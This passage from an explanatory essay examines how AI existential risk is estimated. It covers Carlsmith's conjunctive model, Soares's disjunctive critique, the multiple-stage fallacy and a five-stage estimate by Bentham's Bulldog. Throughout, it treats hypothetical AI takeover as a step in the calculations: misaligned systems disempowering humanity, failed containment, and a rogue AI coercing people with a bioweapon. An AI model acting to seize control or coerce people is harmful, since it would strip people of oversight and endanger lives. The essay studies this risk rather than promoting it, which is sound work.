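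Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. If it arises because some people are gloomy by temperament and answer every question pessimistically, removing it might be an improvement. But the answers can also be correlated for good reasons. Someone who expects companies and governments to handle AI badly should expect them both to deploy dangerous systems and to fail to correct the damage. Shuffling the answers would then discard part of what that person believes.

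Correlation also distorts the result more here than it did in the toy galaxy, where it greatly changed the average number of inhabited stars but barely changed the chance of an empty galaxy. The probability of a single catastrophe is itself an average, so correlation distorts it directly.

### The value of knowing which world we are in

Bates did not conclude that AI risk is negligible. He remarked that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried a 1.6% chance of killing him. His strongest argument is that two situations with the same average risk can call for different strategies if someone can find out more before acting.

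Bates gave the example of someone buying a new house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty. The buyer first learns only that the house has a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that any house wired by an electrician named Smith has a 50% chance of fire each year, while every other house has a 1% chance. The average risk is still 10%, but it now makes sense to find out who wired the house. If Smith did, the owner should rewire or sell; otherwise, the owner can more or less stop worrying.

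Suppose, for illustration, that a fire costs $200,000, and that rewiring costs $30,000 and cuts the risk to 1%. Over a single year, an owner who knows only the average risk of 10% would leave the wiring alone and expect to lose $20,000. Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses for the average to be 10%, so an owner who could check, and rewired only if Smith had done the wiring, would expect to lose about $7,500. Checking is therefore worth about $12,500, even though it doesn't change the average risk the owner started with.

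Bates wanted funders to treat AI in the same way. If the risk is high, it could be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to prevent a disaster. If it is low, countries could treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust until something goes wrong and then responding on a massive scale. He compared the runs below 3% with those above 35% and found that the disempowerment step was the most useful for telling them apart, leaving aside deliberate misuse. He therefore recommended more research on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. (The summary in the PDF names the difficulty of alignment instead, although the analysis in the same document favours containment.)

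This argument would work just as well if the average were 10% or 20% instead of 1.6%. But it assumes that the spread represents facts about the world that people could discover, as the buyer could discover who did the wiring. The spread in Bates's runs comes from disagreement between respondents, which may not represent such facts.

A commenter illustrated the problem with two people who would both answer 50% on the survey. One thinks the outcome depends on pure chance, like a coin flip in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and can't tell which. Research could be very valuable on the second view but useless on the first. If all 42 respondents held the second view and gave the same answers, resampling would show no spread.

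Even if the risk really does vary between possible worlds, that doesn't settle how much people can do about it. The commenter from the FTX Foundation imagined a two-stage draw with a 10% chance of producing a dangerous ball. The first stage might set the risk at either 99.1% or 0.1%, with the low risk nine times as likely. Someone who can affect only the second stage can do little, because the outcome is nearly certain by then, but someone who can affect the first stage could remove almost all of the danger.

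The survey leaves the same question open about AI. Suppose a quarter of respondents think alignment will almost certainly be easy and the rest think it will almost certainly be hard. They might disagree about a fixed technical fact, which no policy could change. Or they might disagree about who will build AGI, because a few well-funded companies could afford large safety teams but many small developers could not. Governments can influence who builds AGI, so in that case they could make the dangerous outcome less likely, not just find out whether to expect it.

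Bates's advice to study containment could still be good, because containment was the one step where experts and non-experts differed widely. But some of the evidence about whether people can contain a very capable AI may come only from building one, whereas a homeowner can check the wiring before there is a fire.

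## Does catastrophe need many failures or only one?

Carlsmith and Bates multiplied probabilities because they assumed that a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. This kind of argument is called conjunctive, while an argument in which any one of several conditions is enough is called disjunctive. The EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's report as an example of the conjunctive approach and a 2022 essay by Nate Soares as an example of the disjunctive one.

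Whether an estimate lists the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival can decide the answer. If catastrophe requires six conditions, each with a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is 4.7%. If survival requires six conditions with those same chances, the chance of survival is 4.7% and the risk is 95.3%. Nobody could consistently accept both calculations, because the chances of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%. But someone with no strong opinion about any single step, who answers 60% to everything, could reach either figure depending on which list they saw.

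### Soares's case that survival is the narrow target

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained his disagreement with Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He started from Carlsmith's three-step version, which keeps the steps about timelines and alignment difficulty and replaces the rest with one step, that the dangerous systems disempower humanity. Carlsmith's figures for these steps give about 5%, while Soares's figures of 85%, 95% and 95% give 77%.

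Much of this gap comes from different beliefs about the world. Carlsmith hoped that smaller disasters would serve as warnings. Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and that people would waste any warning they got. He noted that the coronavirus pandemic had cost about ten trillion dollars, and he did not expect governments to respond even by ending research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

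Soares also objected to the method. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% at each of n steps, the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the number of steps. If so, the three-step version should have given a much higher figure than the six-step version. It did not, though Carlsmith gave that check little weight. Soares's own total, however, fell from 77% to 69% when he quickly filled in all six steps, as he had guessed it would.

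Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of survival, because some readers think it virtuous to doubt whatever claim they are shown. In that version, humanity survives if at least one step fails. Soares replied that this leaves the structure unchanged, and that the real test is an argument in which survival requires several conditions to hold together. He supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Purely as an illustration, he gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

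Carlsmith answered, correctly, that this result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three. If humanity would still have a 30% chance of surviving with one or more of them missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

Soares developed the survival argument in his 2022 essay, after several people told him that catastrophe sounded like a narrow target for AI to hit. He thought survival was the narrow target, and put the risk of catastrophe above 90% within our lifetimes. He argued that survival would require technical solutions, well-run AI teams and global coordination, among other things. He accepted that these conditions are correlated, and that a good enough technical solution might make coordination less necessary. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and at least as high as the chance that he has misjudged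 humanity's competence. This makes his 90% depend much more on his low opinion of that competence than on the number of conditions he lists.

Erik Jenner raised a similar problem with Bates's survey. Some respondents will answer close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and others will forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Both habits lower the estimated risk in a conjunctive model. Jenner guessed that the same survey with a disjunctive model would have produced a far higher estimate, which he thought would be just as bad. Bates had found only Carlsmith's model to use, and Jenner wondered whether people who think disjunctively are less inclined to write down probabilities and multiply them.

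### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying badly judged probabilities. The usual example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. The term covers three separate errors.

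The first is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard", in which case each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, or "easy", in which case each has a 10% chance. Within each world, the steps are independent. Each step alone has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives 6%. But the true risk is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is 33%.

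The calculation goes wrong after the first step. If that step happens, the world is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance instead of 50%. The third then has an 89% chance and the fourth 90%. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and 90% gives the correct 33%. In Silver's case, a candidate who had survived three stages probably had some strength that would help him survive the rest.

Another error is avoiding extreme probabilities. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true and someone divides it into 24 equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of 99.6%. A cautious person who gives each step 95% will get 29% for the whole claim.

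People can also treat optional steps as required. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers to Carlsmith's six steps multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed his greater pessimism to the multiple-stage fallacy. If his six figures are right, about a third of the risk he sees must come from catastrophes that skip a step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

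Ben Garfinkel, one of the more optimistic reviewers, was also surprised that his estimates multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a figure closer to 2%. He thought the number of steps might have biased his answer downwards even if the argument is conjunctive. But the mismatch alone doesn't show which number is wrong, since people can also misjudge a risk when they estimate it directly.

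### Why Carlsmith still multiplies

The multiplication itself is valid. For any three events, the chain rule of probability states that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds however strongly the events are correlated, provided each probability assumes the earlier events have happened. The product is the probability that all three happen, so it leaves out any other route to the same outcome.

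Carlsmith argued that refusing to split a claim can hide how much the claim requires. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which a sensible person should break into parts. He thought the case for AI catastrophe has at least two parts, since AI has to arrive and people then have to die because of it. He thought three parts was close to the minimum.

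He agreed with Soares that a common cause might connect the steps, and thought a good argument should make any such cause a separate step. He suggested a version with two questions: whether AGI will arrive by 2070, and whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right that it would probably be fatal. Someone who answered 65% and 20%, and took "probably fatal" to mean 90%, would get a risk of 12%, not counting any risk if MIRI is wrong.

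Carlsmith doubted that catastrophes that skip one of his steps make up as much as half of the total risk, and even if they did, including them would only double his original estimate of 5%. Poor conditioning, another of the three errors, could matter more. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment step, because an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage might also be able to take over completely. But his first three steps multiply to 21%, so his estimate could not exceed that even if he were certain of the last three. To get near 77%, he would have to change his mind about timelines and the difficulty of alignment.

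A reluctance to use extreme numbers doesn't explain every low estimate. In 2023, 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered the same questions. Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that they gave higher figures than his for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They put the overall risk at 1%. Their 5% for disempowerment is far from the noncommittal 50% that Soares warned about. They may be wrong, but their low total comes largely from their confidence that people would regain control.

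### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The argument revived after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and put the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could each prevent that outcome.

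| What could prevent catastrophe, if nothing earlier has | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, so the risk is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%. Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, on the grounds that he had judged each stage assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

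Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't guarantee that it has been adjusted enough for the condition. The two 70% figures are worth checking for this. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods should look less promising. Developers who have failed twice may also be slow to act on a near miss. Lowering the third figure in the table from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 30% would raise the total from 2.6% to 9%.

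This is a big change, but it still leaves Bentham's Bulldog far from the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. His first two stages alone limit the risk to 27%. His largest disagreement with them, which better arithmetic can't settle, is over whether ordinary training will produce safe systems. He gives this a 70% chance and, on his reading, they give it almost none.

One of his supporting arguments is weaker. He suggested that someone who distrusts detailed reasoning about AI might give each of the five stages a 50% chance, which makes the risk about 3%. But if that person instead gave 50% to each of five conditions for survival, the risk would be 97%. Harms made a similar objection with an example about time. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone makes the modest-sounding guess that its chance of surviving each year is 99%, the chance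 of extinction over the century is 63%.

Harms also listed dangers that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human control through competition with AI. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of about 8%, so they disagree partly about what the 2.6% should cover. Harms had a stronger point about the chance of a global ban, which Bentham's Bulldog had included in his first stage. If the risk looks low partly because people may take drastic action, the low estimate isn't a reason to avoid that action.

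Yudkowsky attacked the 80% that Carlsmith gave the incentives step, which led to a separate dispute about the step's wording. A commenter pointed out that it concerns strong incentives to build APS systems in particular, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter gave the step 90% to 95% rather than more, because some other kind of AI might turn out to be more competitive by the time APS systems were possible. Someone else offered to bet that the condition was already met, with spending of more than $1 billion a year as the test, but the commenter had a much larger sum in mind.

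Carlsmith's total hardly depends on who was right, since raising this step to 100% would increase it only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The commenter who defended Carlsmith's wording still agreed that he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, because an AI takeover could happen without strong incentives to build APS systems.

### A hundred AI systems

Harms gave one reason to think that any one of many possible failures could be enough for an AI catastrophe. Even if nearly all superintelligent systems are safe, a single rogue system might be able to take control, for example by threatening everyone with a biological weapon, so the risk seems to grow with every new system.

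Suppose there are 100 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If these chances are known and independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose that all the systems share an unknown rate, which has a one-in-ten chance of being 10% and is otherwise zero. The average chance per system is still 1%, and the expected number of disasters is still one. But the probability of at least one disaster falls to about 10%, because a disaster is almost certain if the rate is 10% and impossible if it is zero.

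This is the empty-galaxy calculation with AI systems in place of stars. If the average rate stays the same, uncertainty about the rate the systems share can lower the probability of at least one disaster but can't raise it. The Fermi lesson therefore does apply to AI risk when many similar systems could each cause a catastrophe, and in that case it weakens the disjunctive argument.

Correlation between different kinds of failure has the same effect. In the example of the hard and easy worlds, suppose any one of the four steps is enough for catastrophe. Treating the steps as independent gives a risk of 94%, while the correct figure is 67%. So correlation raises the risk from 6% to 33% if catastrophe needs all four steps, but lowers it if one is enough.

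A safe record is also more reassuring if the systems share a failure rate than if their chances of failure are independent. If 20 of the 100 systems have run safely and the chances are independent, the other 80 still carry a 55% risk. If the rate is shared, 20 safe systems cut the chance that it is 10% from one in ten to about 1.3%, and the risk from the other 80 also falls to about 1.3%. But this is reassuring only if the later systems resemble the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that work on weaker AI to fail on superintelligence, in which case the first 20 systems would provide little evidence about the most dangerous of the rest.

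### Models with a different structure

Real risks may fit neither pattern. The EA Forum's entry gives the example of a disaster that happens if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds alone. If the three are independent, with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 20%, the risk is 40%. Assuming that all three are necessary would give 5%, and assuming that any one is enough would give 80%. Doubt about which conditions matter and how they combine is called structural uncertainty. Bates's resampling dealt only with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers.

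In a second essay, Bates changed the structure of his model by adding time dependence, which lowered the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. This fall of about a third is much smaller than the difference between needing every condition and needing only one.

In 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander built an interactive model based on Carlsmith's report, in which readers can enter their own assumptions. This makes it easier to see which disagreements affect the overall estimate. But someone who thinks Carlsmith chose the wrong steps would have to change the model's structure, not just its probabilities.

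Jenner suggested building several models, weighting each by how plausible it seems, and averaging their results. Using the two six-step calculations at 60%, someone who gives the conjunctive model a weight of 90% and the disjunctive model 10% would put the risk at about 14%, three times the conjunctive figure. Most of that 14% comes from the disjunctive model, which they consider unlikely, so the weights need at least as much scrutiny as the probabilities of the steps.
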